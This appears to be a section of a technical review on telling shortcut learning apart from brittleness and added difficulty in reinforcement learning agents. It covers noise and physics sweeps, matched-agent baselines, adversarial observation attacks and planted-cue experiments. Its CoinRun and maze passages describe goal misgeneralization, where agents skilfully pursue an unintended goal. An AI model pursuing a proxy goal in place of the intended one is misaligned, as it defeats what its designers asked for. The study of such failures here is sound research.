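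The ideal comparison requires a separate model trained on examples from the test conditions, but there were too few of them. Where possible, a model was trained on a mixture of examples from the training and test conditions instead. On the wheat task, this mixed model reached 63.3% accuracy on the test images, compared with 49.6% for the ordinary model. In reinforcement learning, a simulator can produce as much experience as needed at any perturbation level, so the main obstacle is the extra training runs.

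Mixed training is still worth borrowing, because it tests whether one policy can do well at both levels. Suppose the robot at the fork trains half the time at p = 0.1 and half at p = 0.3. The lamp is then right 80% of the time on average, so the robot learns to follow the arrow, which is right 85% of the time at both levels. It scores 5 points less than the lamp-follower at p = 0.1 and 15 points more at p = 0.3. A poor score at both levels would have suggested that the levels demand different behaviour, although the agent might also have needed longer to learn.

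Benjamins and colleagues use a version of the gap to the matched agent that they call the optimality gap, which is the difference between the best possible return and the policy's actual return, averaged over the test contexts. The best possible return is usually unknown, so they suggest estimating it by training a separate agent on each context, but they warn that these agents may not reach it. Noise can make learning harder as well as acting, and agents trained without noise sometimes beat matched agents. The gap is then too small or even negative. Scores also vary between seeds, so each level needs more than one matched agent.

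Agents trained under the test perturbation don't always outperform those trained without it, even on average. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared agents trained with and without noise on simulated control tasks. When the noise affected observations or actions, training with it clearly improved performance in noisy tests, so part of the original agents' loss came from not having trained with noise. When the noise affected the environment itself, training with it had no clear benefit. That result gives no reason to suspect a shortcut, but it doesn't rule one out, since the noise-trained agents may have learned badly.

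Even a large, reliable gap does not prove that an agent relies on a shortcut. At p = 0, the robot that follows the arrow scores 15 points below its matched agent, which has learned to follow the lamp and never makes a mistake. The lamp-follower has the same gap at p = 0.3, but at p = 0 the agent using the lamp, which is the shortcut, is the one ahead. This can happen because matched agents learn from reward and have no information about what the designers intended. For the same reason, the lamp-follower has no gap at p = 0 or p = 0.1.

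### Why a fall in easier conditions is stronger evidence

At levels harder than the training level, all four causes can lower an agent's score. At easier levels, greater difficulty can't explain a drop. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) base their tests on this argument in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They note that earlier work had mostly made games more complicated, and that a drop in score on a harder game doesn't prove that the agent learned the wrong thing. HackAtari, their collection of altered Atari games, consists mostly of simplifications. In Freeway, for example, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and in one altered version all the cars stand still. They used human players to check that the altered games were no harder.

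A falling score is weak evidence of a shortcut if agents without one often do worse too. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all agents have a shortcut. If 80% of them do worse at a harder level, but so do 60% of the other agents, a fall raises the probability of a shortcut from 50% to only 57%. If 40% of agents with a shortcut do worse at an easier level, but only 5% of the others do, a fall there raises the probability to 89%, even though the easier test misses 60% of the shortcuts.

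Testing at easier levels would miss the lamp-follower, whose score rises to 100% at p = 0 because the lamp becomes more reliable as the noise decreases. The counting robot fails at zero disturbance. Easier levels can expose reliance on a cue that needs the noise to be present, but an agent that relies on a cue the noise merely weakens will score higher. A good score in easy conditions is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned the intended skill.

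Less noise usually makes a task easier, but experimenters also need to check that a level is easier by testing whether a matched agent scores at least as well there as the original agent did at its training level.

### Policies tuned to noise

Delfosse and colleagues go too far when they say that testing on simplified tasks ensures that a drop in score reveals flawed reasoning. Simplifying a task rules out added difficulty as the cause, but the score may also fall because the agent learned a policy suited to the noise it trained with. *Dynamic Programming*, a section of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, analyses a game called Frozen Lake that illustrates this. The agent crosses a four-by-four grid of ice from one corner to the opposite one, avoiding four holes. On non-slippery ice, every command works. On slippery ice, a command works one time in three, and otherwise the agent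 slides to one side or the other.

The lake is small enough to compute the best policy for each kind of ice directly, so the results don't depend on how well an agent learned. The textbook includes a calculation of how often two policies reach the goal within 100 steps on slippery ice. The two policies' results on calm ice follow from the map.

| Policy computed for | Success on calm ice | Success on slippery ice |
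|---|---|---|
| Calm ice | 100% | 4.5% |
| Slippery ice | 0% | 73.0% |

The policy for calm ice takes a shortest path, which runs past the holes. When the ice becomes slippery, its success rate falls by 95.5 percentage points. Added difficulty accounts for 27 of those points, because even the policy made for slippery ice fails that much more often than the best policy does on calm ice. The other 68.5 points are the gap between the two policies on slippery ice. Neither policy relies on a spurious cue, since both choose their moves from the agent's true position and each is suited to the ice it was made for.

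In the other direction, the best policy for slippery ice drops from 73% to zero on calm ice, even though calm ice is plainly easier. Its score there is 100 points below that of the matched policy. On slippery ice, this policy sometimes steers into a wall, including in the starting corner. Commanding "left" there can only leave the agent where it is or slide it down the left-hand side, which is a better route than the top row, so the agent eventually slides down. On calm ice, the same command keeps it against the wall forever.

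The scores can't show whether a feature is spurious without some account of what the agent was supposed to learn. If the designers wanted an agent that could cross any ice, one that needs to slip in order to move has learned a kind of shortcut, and the sweep correctly detected the problem. If they wanted the best way across this particular ice, its policy is not a fault. Much the same is true of the robot at the fork, whose lamp-following policy was optimal at p = 0.1.

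Sutton and Barto's textbook section *Q-learning* describes a grid in which an agent walks from one end of a cliff to the other. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for falling, which also sends it back to the start. It moves at random on 10% of steps to explore. An agent trained with Sarsa, an algorithm that takes these random moves into account, learns to stay well back from the edge. An agent trained with Q-learning learns the short route along the edge and scores lower during training because it sometimes falls off.

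If the random moves stop, the edge becomes the best route. On the usual grid of four rows and twelve columns, it takes 13 steps, compared with 17 along the top row. An agent that keeps to the top row is then 4 points behind a matched agent, even though its own score improves a little because nothing pushes it off course any more. A cautious policy can therefore score below the matched agent in easier conditions without scoring below its own training-level result. How much caution is right also depends on where the agent might slip. In a version of the same grid in *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs* (2026), the edge is fairly safe in clear weather, but ice on six cells near the cliff often makes a detour through the upper rows the better choice.

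Agents trained with noise have had mixed results when it is removed. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) found that language-model agents trained in deliberately imperfect environments also improved in undisturbed ones. In one experiment in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents trained with noise and tested without it still completed the task better than the baseline agents. However, they did notably worse on an additional goal than agents that had noise in both training and testing, or in neither. The lower score in easier conditions might have come from a shortcut, from tuning or from unfamiliar inputs, and the scores don't distinguish between these causes.

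Experimenters can test the tuning explanation by running a policy known to be sound through the same sweep. In a small task like Frozen Lake, they can compute the best policy for the training level. In a larger one, they may be able to write a simple controller that uses only the intended feature and adjust it until it does well at the training level. If this policy also fails in easier conditions, the agent's failure there is no longer good evidence of a shortcut. Tuning becomes a less likely explanation if the sound policy does well in those conditions and the agent does not. The main alternative to a shortcut is then that the network received inputs it had never learned to handle.

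## Sweeps over physics, noise and attack strength

Researchers in robotics and game playing have often tested trained agents under unfamiliar physics, noise or attacks. Most wanted to know which training method gives the most robust agents, and few checked what a failing agent had relied on. The agent may have relied on a spurious cue, or it may have been brittle, meaning that it did worse away from its training level for some other reason.

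### Training for the worst case

In 2016 Rajeswaran and colleagues proposed EPOpt, a training method for simulated robots whose bodies vary from one episode to the next. The algorithm collects a batch of episodes, keeps the fraction ε with the lowest returns and learns only from those. It looks for the policy π that maximises

E[J(π, c) | J(π, c) ≤ y], where y satisfies P(J(π, c) ≤ y) = ε.

With ε = 0.1, the robot in effect trains on the worst tenth of its episodes. A year later, Pinto and colleagues trained simulated walking robots against an opponent, a second program trained to knock them off balance.

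Training under hard conditions may raise an agent's scores under disturbance by making a spurious cue unreliable, but it may also do so by teaching the agent to walk more slowly and carefully. Both explanations predict much the same improvement, so higher scores alone don't show that ordinary agents relied on a shortcut.

### Memorised moves and sticky actions

Sticky actions test whether an agent relies on one particular shortcut, a memorised sequence of moves. At the 25% stickiness used in the Breakout tests, a sequence of ten commands, each different from the one before, is carried out unaltered only 5.6% of the time (0.75¹⁰), and a sequence of twenty only 0.3% of the time. A program such as the Brute, which replays a good sequence, soon makes moves that no longer fit the state of the game, but an agent that watches the ball can correct for a repeated command.

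However, a steady score under sticky actions rules out little besides blind replay, because some kinds of memorisation survive them. An agent that has memorised which way to turn on each square of one maze can recover when a repeated action carries it to the wrong square, since it knows the turn for that square too, but it would be lost in any other maze. This may be part of the reason why *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that added randomness doesn't necessarily detect overfitting.

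### Six control tasks in three versions

In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Packer, Gao and colleagues varied the physics of six standard tasks. In CartPole, a cart balances a pole, and in MountainCar, a car has to climb a hill. In Acrobot and Pendulum, the agent swings a pendulum up or holds it up. HalfCheetah is a simulated walker with two legs, and Hopper has one. Each task has two or three adjustable parameters, such as the mass of the car or the friction of the joints.

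Every task comes in three versions. In the deterministic version (D), all parameters keep their default values. In the random version (R), the simulator draws each parameter at the start of an episode from an interval around the default. In the extreme version (E), it draws each parameter from one of two intervals, one below that range and one above it. For example, HalfCheetah's friction is 0.8 in D, between 0.5 and 1.1 in R, and either 0.2 to 0.5 or 1.1 to 1.4 in E. Because all the parameters in E are outside the random range at once, you can't tell from a failure in E which parameter caused it.

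Packer and colleagues chose these ranges by hand so that an agent trained on D would struggle in R and fail in E. Performance therefore falls partly by design, so the fall is weak evidence of how fragile agents are in general. Differences between tasks and between training methods are more informative.

They measured success rates instead of returns. A walking body succeeds if it covers 20 metres, and a CartPole agent succeeds if it keeps the pole up for at least 195 of 200 steps. One reason for using success rates is that changing the physics can change the return even when a robot walks just as far. For example, a heavier torso changes how much energy the robot uses, and the reward function penalizes energy use.

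The agents trained for 15,000 episodes on one version, and the researchers then tested them on 1,000 episodes of each version. If S(A, B) is the success rate of agents trained on version A and tested on version B, the three summary scores are

Default = S(D, D)

Interpolation = S(R, R)

Extrapolation = [S(D, R) × S(D, E) × S(R, E)]^(1/3).

The table gives the results for PPO with an ordinary feed-forward network, averaged over five runs.

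| Task | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 100% | 100% | 86.2% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 84.1% | 90.2% |
| Acrobot | 87.2% | 72.8% | 64.9% |
| Pendulum | 0% | 31.8% | 0% |
| HalfCheetah | 96.6% | 95.0% | 38.5% |
| Hopper | 85.5% | 39.7% | 10.4% |
| Average | 78.2% | 70.6% | 48.4% |

The scores in a row don't form a response curve, because the middle column describes different agents, which trained on the random version (R). The last column combines two tests of the agents trained on D with one test of the agents trained on R. Packer and colleagues report that agents trained on D usually lost a good deal of performance in R and more in E, but the three scores don't give the size of each loss.

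The averages also include Pendulum, which PPO never learned in the deterministic version, so PPO's success rate on that task could not fall. Without Pendulum, the averages are 93.9%, 78.3% and 58.0%.

### Why the hoppers fell

Hopper has the most dramatic results, but their cause is hard to assign. An agent trained on R is a matched agent for tests on R, except that it trains on a range of conditions instead of a single level. Hopper agents trained and tested on R succeeded 39.7% of the time, about 46 points less than those trained and tested on the default physics. In the earlier decomposition of a fall in success, those 46 points would count as added difficulty, and only a loss beyond them would be attributed to the agents trained on D.

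However, Packer and colleagues recovered about 41 of the 46 points by training hoppers on R with EPOpt added to PPO, using all the episodes at first and later only the worst 10%. These hoppers succeeded in 80.8% of tests on R, though results varied widely between runs. Most of the 46 points were therefore lost because varied physics made the task harder for plain PPO to learn, not because no policy could control the robots. "Added difficulty" can mean either that the best achievable score is lower or that the matched agent did not get close to it.

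HalfCheetah gives a clearer comparison. PPO agents trained and tested on R scored 95.0%, almost as well as the 96.6% for those trained and tested on D. If D-trained agents did much worse in R, the cause would therefore have to be mainly their training, but their score in R is reported only as part of the extrapolation figure.

EPOpt did worse than plain PPO on CartPole, MountainCar and Acrobot by at least one of the three measures, and when combined with A2C, another standard algorithm, it usually failed to learn. RL², a method that tries to identify the current physics from recent experience, also trained badly on most tasks. Packer and colleagues concluded that, overall, ordinary algorithms trained on varied conditions generalised better than these specialised methods.

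### Extreme conditions can be easier

In MountainCar, PPO agents scored higher on extrapolation than on interpolation. Packer and colleagues suspected that the extreme version (E) contained many easy episodes, in which a strong push acts on a light car. To check, they plotted the rewards of agents trained on D against push strength and car mass. These agents did best in the regions belonging to E, especially where the push was strong. The same plot for Pendulum showed the opposite pattern.

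The default push in MountainCar is 0.001, while the random version draws it from 0.0005 to 0.005, so about 89% of random episodes have a stronger push than the default. These ranges suggest that distance from the training level doesn't measure difficulty here. If an agent did better with strong pushes and worse with weak ones, pooling all the extreme tests would hide the difference.

Videos of HalfCheetah give the best clue to what the agents had learned. Cheetahs trained on D ran with a fairly level body. Those trained on R and E leaned forward and took shorter, stiffer steps, which made them slower but helped them recover after falling on their faces. Packer and colleagues suggest that this gait developed to cope with difficult physics. The D-trained cheetahs therefore seem brittle, with a fast gait that suited only one body. None of the six tasks uses images, so the agents had no backgrounds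 or colours to exploit, though they could still have used subtler cues.

### Noise that makes a matched agent worse

Matched agents can be poor yardsticks even on tasks much smaller than Hopper. Bono and colleagues, who found that agents trained without noise sometimes beat matched agents in noisy games, built those games by altering a table of probabilities. The table gives the probability p_ij that an action leads from state i to state j. To each entry they added a random number δ_ij, and then rescaled the row so that it again summed to 1:

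new p_ij = (N p_ij + δ_ij) / (N + Σ_j δ_ij),

where N is the number of states. The random numbers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 at the low noise level or 0.5 at the high one. The program draws new ones before every game, so a matched agent trains at a fixed level of noise but never learns one fixed set of strange transitions.

The formula can produce negative probabilities because some δ values are negative. If the program sets these to zero, roughly 4% of moves at the low level and 17% at the high level send the game to an arbitrary state. For example, PacMan might suddenly be in another corner with the ghosts rearranged.

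A short calculation suggests why training with this noise can be a disadvantage. Let q be the share of moves that end in such a jump. On average,

value of an action = (1 − q) × (its value when the move works normally) + q × (the average value after a jump).

The last term is the same for every action, because the agent can't influence where a jump leads. The noise therefore has little effect on which action is best, except that it makes distant rewards less certain. But it makes experience less informative, since a good move may be followed by a disaster it didn't cause. An agent in the clean game can learn nearly the same policy from more informative experience.

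This fits the view of Bono and colleagues that noise-free agents fall behind mainly when they explore differently from the matched agents. They measured this as the percentage of state-action pairs that only one of the two agents had tried. On average, this percentage was higher in the games where the matched agents won. But they also report positive correlations, 0.43 for PacMan and 0.26 for Pong, between this percentage and the noise-free agents' reward minus the matched agents' reward. Taken literally, this means the noise-free agents tended to do better relative to the matched agents when exploration differed more, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. They may have calculated the reward gap the other way round. Until that is clear, the explanation is plausible but unsettled.

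The effect also appeared with changes other than arbitrary jumps, in versions of PacMan where the ghosts could teleport. Agents trained with ordinary, randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ghosts. Bono and colleagues report similar results for DQN on PacMan, averaged over 50 agents.

Most agents in these experiments use a table that stores a separate value for every action in every complete state of the game. Unlike a neural network, an agent with such a table can't learn to ignore part of the state, so its mistakes come from missing or inaccurate entries. The experiments are therefore poorly suited to finding shortcuts.

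Since a matched agent can set too low a standard, a better one is the best score that any available agent reaches at the test level:

gap to the best agent = max over c′ of J(π_c′, c) − J(π, c),

where c′ runs over all the training levels tried. The comparison can also include agents trained by other methods, such as the EPOpt hoppers. The highest of several noisy averages tends to be too high, so the experimenter should pick the best agent with one set of test episodes and measure its score with another.

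### Constant and random attack strength

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, compared agents trained at constant and at varying levels of attack. They started with a HalfCheetah agent that had trained undisturbed for 20 million steps, and then trained copies of it for 30 million more while an attack altered their observations. If x is the true observation and g is the gradient of the agent's estimated future return with respect to x, the altered observation is

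x′ = x − η g / ‖g‖.

The attack moves the observation a distance η in the direction that lowers this estimate fastest. Some copies trained with a constant η, and others with values drawn uniformly between zero and a maximum. The tests used values of η of 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2.

Agents trained at a constant attack strength did well at that strength, but the benefit didn't carry over well to much weaker or much stronger attacks. Agents trained with random strengths held up over a wider range.

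The best results over the whole range came from a third method, which adjusts the strength to the situation. Schott and colleagues give the example of a narrow bridge. A strong attack there might make crossing impossible, and then the agent would have nothing to learn from. Their method aims to keep the attack weak enough that

Q_attacked ≥ Q_worst + α (Q_normal − Q_worst),

where each Q is the return that the best policy could achieve from that point under the chosen attack, the worst attack or no attack. With α = 0.6, at least 60% of the difference between the normal and worst cases remains within reach. Specialists still beat this method slightly at some strengths.

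The specialists look a little like the counting robot, which depends on lost commands. If an attack always shifts the observation by the same distance in a predictable direction, an agent could learn to subtract a fixed correction and so come to depend on the attack. That correction would cause an error when there was no attack and would be too small for a stronger one.

But Schott and colleagues also tried attacks in random directions and reported the same tendencies. Random pushes average out to zero, so the agent has no standard correction to learn. For those attacks, at least, specialization must have another source, and ordinary noise filtering is enough to produce it.

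Suppose an agent must estimate a quantity with mean 0 and variance 1 from a noisy sensor, and trains with noise of standard deviation 0.5. The best simple rule is to multiply each reading by 1 / (1 + 0.5²) = 0.8. The table compares this rule's average squared error at other noise levels with that of a rule made for each level.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Error of the rule made for 0.5 | Error of the matched rule |
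|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.5 (training level) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The rule uses only the intended signal, yet it beats other rules at its training noise level and falls behind them at lower and higher levels. Its error shrinks when the noise disappears, but not as much as it could. For the cheetahs, it would help to know whether a specialist scored lower under a weak attack than at its own training strength, or only lower than other agents. A drop from its own score would be harder to explain by filtering.

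Another useful test would keep η at the training value and switch from aimed pushes to random ones. Random pushes normally do less harm, so an agent that got worse after the switch would probably have learned to undo one particular attack. The study covers one task with three seeds and doesn't examine what any agent relied on. Its specialists also trained without attacks before training under the constant one, so they only approximate agents trained at a single level.

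### Fixed and rising schedules

Some training methods begin with mild conditions and make them harder. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* compares seven ways of training four simulated walking bodies, with three learning algorithms and five seeds for each combination. What most of these methods vary is a "robustness budget" b. The agent trains in the ordinary simulator, but it values each action as if the next state came from the worst distribution P that satisfies

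KL(P ‖ P₀) ≤ b.

P₀ is the simulator's own distribution, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much two distributions differ. A budget of zero gives ordinary training. The other methods include fixing the budget at 1, raising it steadily from 0 to 1, varying it randomly within that range, and a "self-paced" schedule that raises it faster when extra robustness would reduce the agent's performance less.

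All the agents were then tested on disturbances absent from training. The tests replaced 10% to 50% of actions, added sensor noise at five strengths, or rescaled the physical parameters, with the maximum change set between 10% and 50%. The agents with no budget trained at a disturbance level of zero, so for them this is a held-out sweep. The table gives average returns for Hopper with PPO at each share of replaced actions. Its last column shows how much of the return at 10% remains at 50%.

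| Budget in training | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 790 | 554 | 401 | 309 | 248 | 31% |
| Fixed | 353 | 238 | 136 | 81 | 65 | 18% |
| Rising steadily | 717 | 479 | 346 | 237 | 182 | 25% |
| Random | 343 | 220 | 166 | 143 | 131 | 38% |
| Self-paced | 963 | 666 | 469 | 373 | 292 | 30% |

The self-paced agents have the highest returns at every level, but they lose about the same share of their return as agents with ordinary training. They seem to be better at hopping in general without being proportionally less sensitive to lost actions. The agents with random budgets keep the largest share, mainly because their returns were so low to begin with. Ranking these agents by the steepness of their curves would therefore put one of the weakest groups first.

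On HalfCheetah, the self-paced PPO agents kept 25% of their return as sensor noise rose from the weakest level to the strongest, compared with 14% for agents with no budget. But better exploration could account for some of the improvement. The paper suggests that imagining bad outcomes adds variety to training and stops the agent from settling too early on a poor policy. It doesn't test whether any agent used a spurious cue.

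The advantage of a rising budget over a fixed one is less consistent than the Hopper results suggest. With 10% of actions replaced, the steadily rising budget gave the higher average return in seven of the twelve combinations of algorithm and body: three of the four bodies with PPO, three with SAC (soft actor-critic) and only one with DDPG. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between seeds.

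When the tests rescaled the humanoid body's physics by up to 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, the scores of the PPO agents with no budget stayed nearly constant, at 133, 135, 132, 128 and 127. The same agents scored 588 with 10% of their actions replaced, so they had apparently already lost most of their performance at the first physics level. The tests included no level between zero and 10% to show where the drop occurred.

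Raising the perturbation level gradually during training may also leave a shortcut in place. The counting robot needs 90 commands with none lost, 100 with 10% lost, about 113 with 20% lost and about 129 with 30% lost. If the simulator slowly raises the share of lost commands, the robot can gradually lengthen its count and finish with one that suits only the last level. Drawing a new share at random for each episode would prevent this. A sweep should still include the earlier levels, even though the agent has trained on them, because the agent may have kept only what worked at the end.

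## Experiments with a known, planted cue

In most sweeps over physics and noise, nobody knew what the failing agents had relied on, so nobody could check whether a diagnosis was correct. Experimenters can check this by planting a cue. They make a chosen feature predict reward throughout training, then break the link in testing. Because they know in advance what the shortcut would be, they can see whether the test detects it.

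Researchers can check for false alarms by training a control agent on the same tasks with the planted cue shuffled at random. When the test breaks the link between the cue and the task, only the agent trained on the unshuffled cue should do worse. If both do worse, the test has probably measured difficulty or unfamiliar inputs rather than reliance on the cue.

Planted cues are easier to find than natural ones because whoever planted the cue knows which change will break it. Success with a planted cue shows that a well-chosen test can work, but not that a sweep over, say, sensor noise would have found the same cue.

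### The coin at the end of the stage

The best-known planted cue is the position of a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained PPO agents on a version of CoinRun in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the stage, next to a wall. The agents trained on 100,000 generated stages, so they couldn't succeed by memorising a few routes. In testing, the coin lay at a random spot that the agent could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

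This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to pursue a different goal from the intended one. In a capability failure, the agent dies, gets stuck or wanders about. An agent that falls into the first pit and one that runs skillfully past the coin both get zero return, so experimenters have to record where the agent went as well as its score. Going competently to the wrong place is much more specific evidence of a shortcut than a low score, since added difficulty and unfamiliar inputs also tend to lower scores by making agents clumsy.

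Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition, which compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what the agent did. One explanation is that the agent was pursuing some reward function R. The other is that it was following some fixed rule d with no goal. Each explanation averages over the possibilities, weighted by their prior probabilities η:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

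Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is low but p_agent is on average larger than p_device. A check of this definition used trajectories constructed in a small grid. The calculation gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to trajectories that went efficiently to the goal's old position, and 0.07 to those that followed one memorised route and moved at random when off it. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. Some shortcuts also don't look like goals. The counting robot stops after 100 commands wherever it is, so the absence of goal misgeneralization doesn't rule out a shortcut.

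An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so the researchers worked out how often an agent would collect an invisible coin by accident. Even the agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it less often than an agent ignoring it would, so the coin seems to have had some influence on them.

Moving the coin showed that the agents relied on something about the end of the stage, but it didn't show what. They might have learned to move right or to reach the wall. To test this, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and continued through it every time. But PPO also trains a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward, and the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, so it had learned a different cue from the part that chooses actions, despite the same training.

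The other tasks use mazes. In one, a mouse always finds cheese in the upper right corner during training, and in testing it goes to that corner wherever the cheese is. In another, the agent collects keys and earns reward for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. It trains with twice as many chests as keys. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, it detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needs only half of them. Occasionally it spends the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory display.

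### Moving the coin in some training stages

Langosco and colleagues then varied the share of training stages in which they placed the coin at random. Doing so in just 2% of stages greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. In the cheese maze, they placed the cheese at random within a corner region and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents did better in fully random mazes as the region grew, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large.

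Both experiments are training-level sweeps. A held-out sweep over the share of moved coins would add very little. If q is the share of test stages with a moved coin, then for any frozen policy

J(π, q) = (1 − q) J(π, 0) + q J(π, 1).

Each stage either has a moved coin or doesn't, so the response curve is a straight line whatever the agent has learned, and tests at q = 0 and q = 1 are enough to draw it. Intermediate perturbation levels are informative when they change the episodes themselves, for example by placing the cheese at different distances from the corner.

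### Colour, shape and the random seed

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. The agent seemed to rely more on colour than on shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this in more than 1,000 agents. They noticed that the game shrinks its images before the agent receives them, which made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. The apparent preference for yellow may therefore have arisen partly because the yellow gem was easier to see.

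The experiments used a simpler maze with pure colours, equally visible objects and no dead ends, which cut a training run from about 40 hours to 40 minutes of processor time. The 100 trained agents differed only in their random seed, and each was tested on the same 1,000 held-out levels. Competence was measured by the number of steps taken to reach an object, about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. Preference was measured by which object the agent reached first. An agent heading for one object reached an invisible second object first about 20% of the time, so reaching an object first in 80% of levels counted as a full preference for it.

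Most agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, but several competent agents had no preference. When the researchers made the line green, many agents preferred it, while others still preferred the gem.

The likely reason is that a computer image stores red, green and blue in separate channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line using either channel. In the green channel, a green line looks the same as the yellow line from training. In the red channel, a green line is invisible against a black background, but a yellow gem is still visible. When the researchers trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds, about as many preferred a red line as preferred a green one, though many had no strong preference. This preference accounted for just over half of the variation in how much the agents favoured the yellow gem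 over the red line (R² = 0.56).

"Colour or shape" was thus a poor description of the cue, and the seed determined which channel an agent used. A response curve from one agent is therefore only weak evidence about another agent trained in the same way. Some behaviours are also very rare. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Even if one agent in ten shows a behaviour, a sample of five agents will miss it 59% of the time.

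Brown and Young (2026) later found the opposite preference in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of various colours and shapes, then offered them every pair from a set of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Brown and Young attribute this to a known bias of image-processing networks, but they used different colours, shapes and images from those of Langosco and colleagues, and only one seed per agent. Neither result supports a general rule about which cue an agent will choose.

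The choices were consistent, though. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the probability of choosing object A over object B was

1 / (1 + e^(score(B) − score(A))).

Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 90% of the other pairs. Most of the agents had trained on one goal and then on another, and after the second stage they still somewhat preferred features of the first goal, even when the second goal didn't share them. A shortcut that appears in a sweep may therefore come from an earlier stage of training, whose conditions the experimenter never thought of as the training level.

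Brown and Young also predicted much of this behaviour from the agents' training histories. Their model assigns a value to each feature and raises the values of the current goal's features. When fitted only to agents with one training stage, it predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the order seems to matter less than which goals the agent has trained on.

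### False correlations in driving and robot tasks

*Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) builds false correlations into eight simulated tasks, four in driving and four with a robot arm. In half of the tasks, a feature that matters to the task is correlated with one that doesn't. In Brightness, for example, traffic is heavy by day and light at night during training, and this pattern changes in testing. In the other half, both correlated features matter. In Door, for example, the handle's position is correlated with the door's, and an agent needs to know both.

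The table shows average rewards in two of the tasks, scaled so that ordinary SAC agents score 1 in training conditions.

| Training method | Brightness, training conditions | Brightness, correlation changed | Door, training conditions | Door, correlation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| SAC with Gaussian noise | 1.04 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| SAC with an adversary (ATLA) | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
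| RSC-SAC | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

RSC-SAC, the researchers' own method, tries to break false correlations during training. It takes a recorded state and replaces one of its variables, such as brightness, with the value from another state that differs a lot in that variable but little in the rest. A learned model then predicts what would happen next, and the agent trains on a mixture of real and altered experience.

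On Brightness, the SAC agents lost 0.44 when the correlation changed. The changed task can't have been much harder, because the RSC-SAC agents scored 0.99 on it. The avoidable loss, measured as before by the gap to the best available agent, was 0.43. The designers also knew what they had changed, so reliance on the false correlation is by far the best explanation.

The Door result is less clear. The SAC agents lost 0.92, but the best alternative reached only 0.61, so the comparison shows that 0.53 of the loss was avoidable. The remaining 0.39 could come from added difficulty or from a weakness of RSC-SAC. Ding and colleagues also acknowledge that swapping variables can destroy genuine connections between them.

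Training with noise or an adversary gave no protection on Brightness and little on Door. Such training prepares an agent for small errors in each variable, but a change from heavy to light daytime traffic is a large and orderly one. The reverse also holds, because a noise sweep can miss a planted correlation. Ding and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the task of lifting an object, which has a false correlation of its own:

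| Training method | No noise | Noise of 0.01 | Noise of 0.1 | Correlation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| RSC-SAC | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.98 |

The two kinds of agent look the same at the higher noise level, although only the SAC agents do worse when the correlation changes. SAC does look worse at the lower noise level, but agents trained with noise of 0.01 scored 0.96 there, which suggests that SAC did worse because it hadn't been trained with noise. Training with noise apparently didn't stop agents from relying on the correlation, since those trained with Gaussian noise scored only 0.31 when the correlation changed, though their training may have used a different amount of noise. Someone who had only the noise scores could easily have concluded that the noise-trained agents didn't rely on the correlation.

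### Removing a cue or reversing it

An experimenter who has identified the right cue can still choose the wrong way to disrupt it. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads images and text, to rate the quality of photographs. They added a piece of text to each prompt: a letter A or B, a claim that the image came from a good or bad source, a suggested rating, or a neutral sentence that appeared once or eight times.

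The researchers trained two models for each kind of text. For one model, the text matched people's ratings of the image's quality on about 90% of the training images. For the control model, the researchers shuffled the text across images. The table gives the rank correlation between each model's ratings and people's ratings, where 1 is a perfect match in order and 0 is no relation. Each cell lists the model with the planted cue first and the control second.

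| Added text | Cue as in training | Cue reversed | Cue removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A or B | 0.843 / 0.818 | 0.799 / 0.819 | 0.821 / 0.818 |
| Good or bad source | 0.881 / 0.823 | −0.027 / 0.819 | 0.781 / 0.821 |
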